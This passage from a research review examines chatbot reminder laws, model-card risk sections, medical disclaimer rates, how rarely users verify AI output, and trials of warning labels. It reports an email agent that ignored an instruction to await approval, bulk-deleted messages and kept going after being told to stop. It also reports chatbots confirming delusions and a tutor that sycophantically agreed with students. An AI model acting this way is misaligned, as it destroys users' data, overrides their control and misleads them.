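New York has also gone beyond reminders. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law on 28 October 2026, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026). From January 2027, it will bar companies from giving minors a chatbot that suggests it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions. The bill, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), also forbids flattery and the use of personal details that the minor shared more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. It leaves the older reminders in place. Both states have moved towards regulating how chatbots behave as well as the content of their notices.

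According to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, and all twelve laws require operators to disclose that the user is talking to AI. Some require the disclosure only at the start, while others require operators to repeat it. Only the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force.

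### The case against reminders

In their opinion paper *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026), Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argue against relying on these reminders. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains their reasoning. The laws assume that people become dependent partly because they forget that chatbots are not human, but several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know this and become attached anyway.

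They also think that reminders could do harm in three ways:

- **More attachment.** People may confide in a chatbot because a machine will not judge them or gossip, and confiding strengthens closeness. A reminder could therefore encourage more of it.
- **Distress.** Some users draw comfort from a chatbot and are also sad that it is not human. A reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone.
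- **Suicidal thoughts.** In the most extreme cases, a user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot in its own.

*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) also found that users attached emotional significance to their conversations even though they knew the system was artificial. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* felt sad that they were "venting to an AI" because they had no one else to talk to, the kind of distress that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe.

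*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a more severe case. An isolated user had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion chatbot over more than a year when an update made it colder and more distant. The user had always recognised that it was not human, but felt rejected, grieved for it and stopped using it. The change ended the dependence but caused considerable distress, which a count of hours spent with the chatbot would have missed.

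Studies of attached users leave out people who avoided becoming attached because they knew the chatbot was not human. People can also know a fact without having it in mind at a given moment, which is why cars display reminders to watch the road, even though drivers know they should. The studies show that awareness does not reliably prevent attachment, but a reminder could still weaken it in some people.

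Some evidence goes against the claim about confiding. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, 22 adults talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. They disclosed more to "Sam". *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* likewise found that AI created more closeness than human partners only when the researchers labelled it as human. Both results suggest that people hold back somewhat when they learn that they are talking to a machine. But the labels in these experiments changed what participants believed, and a reminder would not do that for most companion users, who already know they are talking to a machine.

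The suicide risk is the most serious of the three possible harms and has the least evidence behind it. Campos-Castillo points to a young person's final message, which expressed a wish to join the chatbot. The message is evidence that such a wish can exist, but not that a reminder would create or strengthen it. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to do less harm in less emotional conversations, and they call for research on when to send reminders and when to pause them.

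### Whom reminders might still help

Laestadius directs the criticism at rules for people who "knowingly seek out a chatbot", but others may not know that they are talking to one. In *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human*, 31 of 92 participants identified a heart-health chatbot as human after conversations averaging 13 minutes. Young children may be more easily confused than these participants, and being told once that a companion is a machine may not be enough for them to keep it in mind. This is a good reason to give a clear notice at the start, in language a child understands, but a weaker reason to repeat it to a teenager like Setzer, who already knew.

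People who are losing touch with reality are a harder case. Atherton lists an allegation that OpenAI's GPT-4o reinforced a California man's delusions before he attempted suicide in March 2025. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a chatbot could periodically break character and remind users that it is playing a role, but adds that such measures need testing. Such a reminder might help someone who has begun to think that a companion chatbot is conscious.

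Reminding people that a chatbot is not human may also address the wrong belief. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, cites a study in which people's views shifted more when they saw a chatbot as intelligent. Seeing it as conscious was a weaker predictor of the shift. The study used general knowledge questions, so it is only indirect evidence about delusions. But someone who trusts a chatbot because they think it is cleverer than any human already agrees that it is not human, and would need to learn instead that it can be wrong even when it agrees with them.

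The advice to take a break is probably the more useful half of California's notice for very long sessions. It could interrupt a conversation whatever the user believes about the chatbot, and an operator could easily check whether people log off afterwards. But three hours is late for a first notice, and a user can dismiss it and carry on, as McGee did with Autopilot's alerts, whereas the session limit in Adam's Law does not depend on the child's decision.

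### What the experiments measured

No published experiment appears to have tested recurring reminders in companion chatbots, and none of the trials below measured whether a reminder prevents harm. The closest is *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which randomly assigned people to one of three versions of a chat. The control group saw an unlabelled chat window. A second group first saw a card saying that their partner was an AI chatbot and not a person. The third group's card also said that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion, and included the full instructions. Disclosing the persuasive aim reduced persuasion, but the trial measured people's views on a policy question, not their attachment to the chatbot.

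Other trials measured dependence or loneliness without testing notices. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks and varied the chat mode (text or voice) and the type of conversation. They detected no significant effect of these conditions on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use.

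In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days. Compared with a control group, these participants became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives. They had chosen the tool themselves, so they knew it was a machine, but knowing this did not prevent the harm.

Changing a chatbot's behaviour affects users' attachment to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers made some models seek a relationship with the user. This raised separation distress by about 6 percentage points, the feeling of being understood by 10, and reliance by almost 3. The result supports the newer laws' restrictions on simulated emotion and intimacy more directly than any existing study supports reminders. However,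 a rise in separation distress is not itself a clinical harm.

A direct test of reminders would need many participants. The *International AI Safety Report* cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of heightened attachment. If a reminder halved that share, a trial would need roughly 31,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few universities could run such a trial, but it would be small for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The company could also vary the wording and timing, and ask users afterwards whether the reminder had upset them.

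The reports that California will require are unlikely to show whether reminders reduce emotional dependence. From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report how many crisis referrals they issued, but not how many reminders they sent or what users did next. Adam's Law requires operators to test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. An operator could pass that test with a reminder that every child notices but that does not change how much they depend on the chatbot.

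## What documentation says, who reads it and how often users check

Most publicly shared AI models have no written warnings for users to notice. Audits of model cards show what developers include and leave out. Usage logs show, less precisely, what users do with AI answers.

### What model cards leave out

Hugging Face is a website where developers share models for anyone to download. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected every model card on the site in July 2024 and searched for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics. Most of the sections were empty. In 52,983 of them, the developer had left the template's request for risk details in place.

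| Models on Hugging Face, July 2024 | Number | Share of all models |
|---|---|---|
| All model repositories | 765,973 | 100% |
| With a model card | 461,181 | 60% |
| With a section on risks | 64,116 | 8% |
| With actual information in that section | 9,668 | 1.3% |
| With text not copied from another card | 2,672 | 0.3% |

*RiskRAG* (2025), which describes a tool for writing better risk sections, reports that about 86% of model cards mention no risks. That figure counts an unfilled template as a mention. If unfilled templates are not counted, the share rises to about 98%.

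Rao and colleagues compared their data with a snapshot from October 2022 and found that the share of cards with a risk section had fallen from 17% to 14%. By their own counts, the share with any real content in that section fell much further, from about 13% to 2%. This share fell because the total number of cards grew fourteenfold, while the number with real content more than doubled.

These figures exaggerate the problem for users, because many of the models are experiments that few people download. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the 32,111 cards in the 2022 snapshot. Fewer than half of all models had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models were also more likely to include a section on limitations (39%, compared with 17% of all cards), though most still lacked one.

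Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the individual risks from the cards and removed duplicates, leaving 2,863 distinct risks. They sorted the risks and 869 entries in the AI Incident Database into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The domain covering overreliance and loss of human agency made up 0.6% of developers' risk mentions, 2% of incidents and 7% of the risks that researchers described.

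The true gap between developers and incidents could be larger than this, because sorting incidents by domain tends to undercount overreliance, as it did in the database's own labels. It could also be smaller, because some developers warn against overreliance without using the word. One card in the catalogue includes the warning that the model "should not be used as a substitute for professional legal advice", which a classifier might label as a limitation of the model. The 0.6% is about 220 of 37,401 mentions, and GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' own in 84% of a sample of 50, so a few mislabelled warnings could change it considerably.

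Developers also have a reasonable excuse for not covering overreliance fully in a model card, because the card describes a model and overreliance usually arises in a product that someone else builds with it. The developer of a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, for example, can't foresee every use.

What developers do write varies widely in quality. Some entries are only general warnings, such as "makes mistakes" or "increases risk to users if used irresponsibly". Others are specific enough to act on, such as a language or dialect in which the model does badly, a kind of image damage that causes errors, or a maximum text length of 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Some models therefore have specific documentation, but only engineers are likely to understand it.

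For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten specialists in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. All ten had come across some form of model documentation, but only six knew of model cards. One said the cards resembled a summary of an academic paper, another complained of "a lot of jargon", and a third person thought the cards were uninformative because they are hard to write. Ten people, some recruited through personal connections, aren't a representative sample, and more specialists probably know of model cards now. But if some experts struggle with the format, most ordinary users will too.

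### Forty-two new model cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card changes how often a model is downloaded. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote new cards averaging about 600 words, which took about 40 minutes each. The team posted 26 of them in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next. They compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they had not changed.

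In the first batch, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison models, so the cards had no visible effect. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 48%), while the comparison models showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have held down the first batch. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after both uploads, and the comparison models were measured over the same holiday. With only 16 models in the successful batch, an unrelated surge of interest in a few of them could account for much of the rise.

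Even a clear result would have shown only that good cards increase downloads, which do not measure safe use. A card that describes serious limitations works as intended when someone with an unsuitable project reads it and chooses another model, yet in this study that decision would have counted against the card. To learn about safety, researchers would need to follow what people built after downloading, for example by checking whether developers who had read about a 128-token limit avoided giving the model longer texts.

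### What large companies publish

Companies that use AI in their products could fill some of the gap, but few mention overreliance in public. *Unmitigated?* reports that six of the world's 100 largest companies acknowledged the risk "overreliance & unsafe use" in their annual reports or other documents, although 96 of the 100 deploy AI. Discrimination was acknowledged by 41 and false information by 16. Among the largest 1,000 companies, an estimated 1.5% acknowledged overreliance (confidence interval 0.6% to 5.5%). These figures measure public attention to overreliance better than the quality of instructions, because a company can warn its users well without telling its investors about the risk. The sample includes only listed companies, which excluded several leading AI developers.

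Some leading developers discuss overreliance in system cards, long reports on a model's tests and risks published at its release. In a section on the subject, OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 predicted that users would check less as models improved, because mistakes would become harder to spot while trust grew. Its recommendations were mostly for other companies. OpenAI urged those building products on GPT-4 to give their users detailed documentation on what the system could and could not do. Users would benefit only if those companies followed the advice.

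More recent advice to users can be very specific about when to check. In August 2026, Anthropic changed how its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission to act. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), recommends that users still review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business and its customers depend on. Errors there would do serious damage, but the advice does not specify which errors to look for, and the same announcement contains evidence that people are poor at such reviews.

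### Whether medical answers still come with a disclaimer

Model cards and system cards mainly reach specialists, and most people are more likely to see a warning in the answer they get. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 17 language models 500 common health questions, three times each, and searched the answers for a statement that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. The average share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

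The decline is probably real, but its steadiness depends heavily on a few models. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had a rate of 57.2%, and if the average gives equal weight to that year's nine models, the other eight averaged about 1.3%. All the tests were run between February and April 2025 through the developers' programming interfaces. The results therefore compare older and newer models as they behaved in 2025, and exclude any standing notice that a chatbot's website displays below the conversation.

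The same paper reports that the disclaimer rate for medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure does not fit the paper's own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images, so even with the other three 2025 models at or near zero, the average should be about 10%.

The definition of a disclaimer affects the results even more than the choice of models. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou did not count advice to see a doctor, but *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) did. Reis and colleagues gave four models 227 real patient questions about undiagnosed symptoms, and 97% of the answers contained a disclaimer or a recommendation to consult a professional. Both teams tested xAI's Grok 3. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers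 in its answers, while Reis and colleagues found an explicit or urgent referral in 89% of them. The two teams also used different questions, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), the newest and largest study to count the two kinds of message, counts them separately. It collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to descriptions of 19 mental health cases.

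| Count | Questions | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025 models | Common health questions | Statement that the model is not a medical professional | 0.97% |
| Reis and colleagues | Undiagnosed symptoms | Any disclaimer or advice to consult a professional | 97% |
| Flathers and colleagues | Mental health cases | Statement that the model is an AI, not a doctor or not qualified | 11% |
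| Flathers and colleagues | Mental health cases | Advice to consult a professional | 85% |

The 11% does not mean that disclaimers have come back since 2025, because mental health questions drew more of them than most other subjects in the earlier study. It is also an average across 41 models that differed widely. Twenty-one gave the disclaimer in fewer than 2% of answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus gave it in 91%. Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern across developers or generations, but the rate fell sharply in some product lines. When the person asking was a patient, it went from 91% for Qwen 3.5 Plus to 4% for Qwen 3.8 Max, and from 62% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

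The 85% is less certain because a language model did the counting. In a sample that people also coded, the human coders found advice to consult a professional in 74% of answers, while the model found it in 85%. The human coders also often disagreed with each other.

Users may lose little when chatbots drop the sentence "I am not a doctor", since almost all of them already know that. Advice to see a doctor at least gives them something to do, but it can lose its force if it appears everywhere. Two raters judged that online advice was initially enough for 77 of the patient questions that Reis and colleagues used, yet three of the four models usually answered even these with an explicit referral. Urgent cases got more urgent wording, so a careful reader could still tell the difference.

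Some answers now contain warnings that are much more useful than a disclaimer, an improvement that a count of disclaimers would miss. In Flathers and colleagues' data, 541 answers mentioned a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative that can cause dependence. All but two warned about dependence, set a time limit or advised against the drug as a first choice. The two exceptions came from older models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

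Warnings may be less common when users upload images. For questions about back pain, *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found health disclaimers in 82.8% of 250 text answers but in only 28% of 50 answers about images. Three leading models included disclaimers in most of their text answers but in none of their answers about images. The image sample is small, but patients who upload a scan are probably even less able to check the answer than those who describe a symptom.

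### How many people read the instructions

Users are already reading when they reach a disclaimer inside an answer, but they have to choose to open a separate document. The best data on how often people do so come from software contracts. In a study published in 2014, Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked the browsing of 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most who opened it read only a small part.

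Few people read a document closely even when it is directly in front of them. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. On average, the students spent 51 seconds on terms of service that would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and 98% did not notice a clause requiring them to give up their first-born child as payment.

Readers have less reason to study a contract than a manual, because they can't change the terms and seldom expect to need them, so the figures are a pessimistic guide to how people read instructions for a product they want to use well. For driver assistance, a 2018 survey for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, measured what owners knew rather than what they had read. About 80% of owners of cars with blind-spot monitoring were unaware of its limitations or wrongly believed that it could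 reliably detect fast-approaching vehicles, cyclists or pedestrians. Manuals usually describe such limits, so most owners either had not read them or did not remember what they had read, and in both cases they lacked information that could help them avoid a crash.

No comparable figure appears to exist for AI instructions or system cards, although developers could easily calculate one from their counts of chatbot users and of people who open the help pages. If the share were as low as for software licences, even a perfect help page would reach at most two users in 1,000. Courts and companies sometimes treat a help page as a warning that the user received, as OpenAI did when it cited one in its defence against the Raine family's lawsuit.

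### How often users check an answer

Users may check an answer without having read a warning, or read the warning and still not check. Surveys suggest that skipping the check is common. In a 2025 study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of AI. The 66% is a share of people rather than answers, so someone who skipped one check counts the same as someone who never checks.

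Browsing data come closer to showing how often users check an individual answer. The Pew Research Center analysed the Google searches of 900 American adults in March 2025. When the results page had an AI summary, users clicked on one of the summary's sources in about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. So people rarely opened a cited source, the easiest check available. Many of these searches were probably trivial, and some users may have recognised the answer as correct. The data don't show whether people clicked more when an error would have mattered.

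In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Language models rated each relevant conversation for "disempowerment potential", the risk that it would lead the user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not their own, or act in ways that did not reflect their values. The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, read only summaries, to protect users' privacy.

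Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, such as when Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Milder cases were more common, and their frequency varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

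In some of the conversations, people seemed to use Claude's words without changing them. They repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and received complete messages with emojis and instructions on when to send them. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users nevertheless rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on users to notice when something is wrong, because many of them were pleased with the answer at the time.

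The study also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, it found evidence that users had adopted a false belief, typically because they had acted on it. In 0.018%, it found evidence that users had taken actions that they regretted or that otherwise did not reflect their values. Sharma, McCain and colleagues consider these figures probably lower bounds, since most people who act on bad advice never return to the chatbot to report it. For the same reason, the logs don't show how often users verify answers. A user who finds a mistake by checking a medical website leaves the same record as one who believes the whole reply. The study was also not designed to count ordinary factual errors, such as a wrong ropeway timetable.

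### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents leave a much better record of how often users check. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by editing files and running commands. Before a risky step, it can show the user a prompt and wait for approval. Each prompt gives the user a chance to check, and the software logs the response.

According to Anthropic's announcement, users of Claude Code approve 97% of these prompts. A developer who reads every command carefully will also approve nearly all of them if nearly all are safe, so that number alone does not prove carelessness. But many users seem to prefer not to be asked. By June 2026, 62% had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

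Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out whether people notice a dangerous command. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and did not know what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

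In the terms used for reliance experiments, the testers followed wrong advice 86% of the time. That figure may be inflated because the testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose from a disaster, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe. The decline over the session may reflect carelessness as well as fatigue, since people who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and may have made up more of the later group. Anthropic did not publish how often testers rejected safe commands, which would show whether the 14% had recognised the danger or were just more inclined to refuse.

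The company also had a reason to publish a low number, since it was announcing a replacement for the prompts. In the new default, called auto mode, a separate AI classifier reviews each action and blocks those it flags as dangerous. It stopped 89% of the commands that the testers saw. The low number is still plausible, because the prompts resemble Autopilot's alerts, which George McGee learned to clear without changing how he drove. People learn to approve a request that appears dozens of times a day and is almost always harmless.

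Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for a whole task, but only 3% of single actions. A plan is easier to read than a shell command, and it comes before the work begins, when changing course is easy. Some plan rejections probably reflect a change of mind or a matter of taste rather than a mistake the user caught. Still, the difference suggests that users will review an agent's work if there are few decisions and each one matters.

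Users can also approve fewer steps without supervising less. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, an earlier Anthropic study found that experienced users let the agent run longer without approving each action, but interrupted it more often. Apparently, they had stopped checking everything in advance and instead watched for problems. This works only if users keep watching and the agent stops when told to.

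Neither condition held reliably in a February 2026 case. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, to her email. By her account, she asked it to suggest which messages to delete or archive and to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting messages in bulk. From her phone, she told it to stop, but it continued, and she had to run to the computer to shut it down.

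Yue said she had come to trust the agent because it had handled the same task well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, so the agent had to condense its record of the conversation to make room, and she believed that this removed her instruction to wait. Her account is the only public evidence for this explanation, but many such systems shorten long conversations automatically, and a summary can omit a crucial sentence.

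Yue knew the risks of AI better than almost any user and had set a rule that required her approval, so a warning that agents make mistakes would have added nothing. More specific information might have helped, such as the fact that the agent can lose earlier instructions when it handles large amounts of text. But the rule existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent had full permission to delete messages. With read-only access, it could still have suggested what to remove, but it could not have deleted anything even if it lost the instruction.

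## Randomized trials of general warnings

Usage logs and surveys show that people often accept AI answers without checking them, but not whether they would check even less without a warning. Randomized trials can measure this, but only a few have tested general warnings about AI, and most of those are small. Studies of warnings on ordinary products go back much further and give an idea of how large an effect to expect.

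### What warnings on ordinary products achieve

Researchers have tested warning labels on cigarettes, alcohol, chemicals and other products for more than 40 years. *Two Essays on Customer Protection Initiatives* (Purmehdi, 2016) combined 243 results from 66 papers with 33,243 participants. It expresses each result as a correlation, r, where 0 means the warning made no difference and 1 means it fully determined the outcome. The average effect of having a warning, compared with none, was 0.24 (confidence interval 0.15 to 0.34) on outcomes ranging from attention to behaviour. If half of all participants behaved safely, an effect of that size would mean that 62% of those with a warning behaved safely, compared with 38% of those without.

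The effect on behaviour averaged 0.39 for labels about safe use, such as an instruction to wear gloves, but only 0.18 for labels about consuming less or stopping. Both figures include studies that compared a better label with a worse one, so they don't isolate the effect of having a label at all. Purmehdi attributes the gap to the greater burden of obeying the second kind. A notice to check an AI's answers resembles a safe-use label, because people can keep using the chatbot. But checking every answer would use up much of the time the chatbot saves, so the burden may be closer to that of cutting down.

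The results also varied widely. Purmehdi estimated that the effect of a warning's presence in any one study could plausibly fall between −0.20 and 0.68, so some warnings probably do nothing or backfire. Cox and colleagues' 1997 meta-analysis of 15 studies likewise found that product warnings promote safe behaviour on average but left much of the variation unexplained.

These averages probably overstate how well AI warnings would work. Laboratory experiments supplied 153 of the results and field experiments only 30, and people behave more carefully when someone is watching. In a 1989 experiment that Purmehdi describes, the presence of one silent bystander changed how far participants complied with a warning. Product studies also count all compliance as success. Unnecessary compliance does little harm when a worker wears gloves to handle a harmless liquid, but a user who obeys an AI warning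 by rejecting a correct answer has made a worse decision.

### ChatGPT's own notice and 186 medical students

The trial closest to everyday chatbot use tested the wording that ChatGPT displays. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short case descriptions, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT always argued for the other, and the student could then switch. One randomly chosen group saw the feedback with a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

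Students switched to the AI's diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the warning and 15.9% with it. The odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59), where 1 means no difference.

The data support a weaker conclusion than the paper's title, which says that such warnings fail. Starting from a switching rate of 15.3%, the two ends of the interval correspond to rates of roughly 8% and 32%, so the warning might have halved the students' use of the advice or doubled it. A trial would need about 680 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 15% to 10%. This one had at most 558 decisions in total, and three decisions by the same student are not independent.

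Students kept their own diagnosis about 84% of the time, so there was also little reliance for a warning to reduce. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility with these students was already too low for a warning to lower it much further. They support this by comparing the students' average weight of advice, 0.15, with the 0.30 reported in earlier research on advice-taking. But a student choosing between two diagnoses either switches or doesn't, so each weight is 0 or 1 and the average just repeats the switching rate. It is also hard to compare with weights from people who give numerical estimates, since they can move part of the way towards the advice.

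The trial's most important limit is that the researchers wrote each case to include signs of both diagnoses, so a student did not make an error by switching or avoid one by refusing. The trial therefore measured how readily students respond to AI advice in general, not overreliance.

The warning may have led students to justify their decisions more often without changing them. Among the students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059).

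### Law-test questions and jars of jellybeans

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested 400 crowdworkers in the United States on questions with known answers, so overreliance could be separated from useful reliance. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated from photographs how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. They first answered alone, then read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

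Each participant was randomly assigned to see one of four versions of the advice. The first was plain. The second always ended with the same disclaimer, an instruction to "verify this information" because the model "may not have complete information about your context". The other two changed the advice itself. The third highlighted the model's least certain words, and the fourth left out the final answer so that readers had to work it out. The table gives results for the logic questions, only for cases where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

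| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The ratio is the rate at which people follow right advice divided by the rate at which they follow wrong advice, calculated using unrounded rates. A ratio of 1 means people follow right and wrong advice equally often, and a higher ratio means they are better at telling the two apart.

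All three changes lowered overreliance on these questions. Highlighting and the missing answer lowered it most, but people who saw those versions also followed less of the right advice, a drop that was not statistically significant. The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04). Across all the groups, participants' confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. The disclaimer group was the only one in which people who followed wrong advice gained significantly less confidence than those who followed right advice.

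On the jars, no version improved the ratio significantly. With the disclaimer, fewer people adopted a harmful estimate almost completely (21%, down from 32%), but fewer also did so with a helpful one (39%, down from 47%). Whether the disclaimer is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is helpful. If 80 of every 100 estimates were helpful, people would adopt about six fewer helpful ones and two fewer harmful ones. This calculation only illustrates the risk, because the fall for helpful estimates might be due to chance and people who moved only part of the way toward an estimate count as not adopting it.

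The positive result on the logic questions also warrants some caution. Bo and colleagues compared the ratio for each of three versions of the advice with that for plain advice, once on the logic questions and at three thresholds for the jars, which makes twelve comparisons. Following their preregistered plan, they did not correct for the number of tests. If none of the changes had any effect, the chance that at least one comparison would look significant is between a quarter and a half, depending on how much the tests overlap. The share of correct final answers to the logic questions did not differ significantly between the groups.

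The results may differ between the two tasks because of what participants could do with the warning. The researchers warned them to verify the advice but also asked them not to consult outside sources, so they could only think again. Thinking again can expose a mistake in a logic question, which contains everything needed to answer it, but it helps much less with a jar in which many of the beans are hidden. The trial therefore tested whether people reconsider after seeing a disclaimer, but not whether they would check a source.

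### A tutor that was often wrong

Jessica Bo also helped to lead a trial in a real course, reported in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*. In spring 2024, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave computer science students at a Canadian university a tutor built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to help with a graded assignment on databases. Of the 199 students who completed the assignment, 188 talked to the tutor. For about half of the students, the researchers instructed the model to end each reply with a disclaimer, such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

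Students answered the first question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. The tutor handled this question badly, tending to agree with whatever a student proposed, and the options included "None of these". Revising lowered students' scores by an average of 0.10 out of 1 mark, while their confidence in the answer rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale.

Students who saw disclaimers lost less, 0.05 of a mark against 0.14 (p = 0.06), and changed slightly fewer of their selections, 1.04 against 1.26 (p = 0.19). Neither difference is statistically significant, so the claim in the paper's discussion that disclaimers improved performance is stronger than these results support. These students also wrote significantly longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22. Bo, Kumar and colleagues think the disclaimers may have led students to explain their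 questions more fully.

The design favoured the disclaimer because most of the advice on the first question was bad, so anything that made students ignore the tutor would raise their marks. That question therefore couldn't show whether the disclaimer would also have made them reject good advice. The same model wrote both the advice and the disclaimer, so the instruction to mention its limits may have changed the advice too. The trial with law-test questions avoided this problem by adding a fixed sentence afterwards.

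None of the students mentioned the disclaimer in their written comments. Many asked for answers they could trust or check more easily, such as replies with references to the textbook. One wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be the tutor's responsibility "and not on me", whereas a general warning places that responsibility on the student.

### What people say they will do

Two further trials asked participants what they planned to do, and both found larger effects. In 2025, Yu, Chen and colleagues showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of two chatbot answers, one about a travel or service decision and the other about sleep and tiredness (*Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*). Half of the participants also saw a short panel below each answer, which said that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for them and advised them to check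 authoritative sources and consult professionals where appropriate. The same half saw source labels, such as "authoritative source A", that did not refer to any real source.

On a seven-point scale, the intention to check the answer averaged 4.72 with these additions and 4.41 without. The intention to rely on the answer hardly differed, at 4.97 with them and 5.03 without. These results are compatible because a person may plan to check an answer and still expect it to be correct.

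The closest measure of behaviour was whether people opened an optional panel of source information, which 42% did in the first group and 27% in the second. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gap could still be due to chance (p = 0.07). The questions about checking appeared above the panel and may have prompted some people in both groups to open it. The labels may also have caused the difference, since a label about sources could easily lead people to look for source information.

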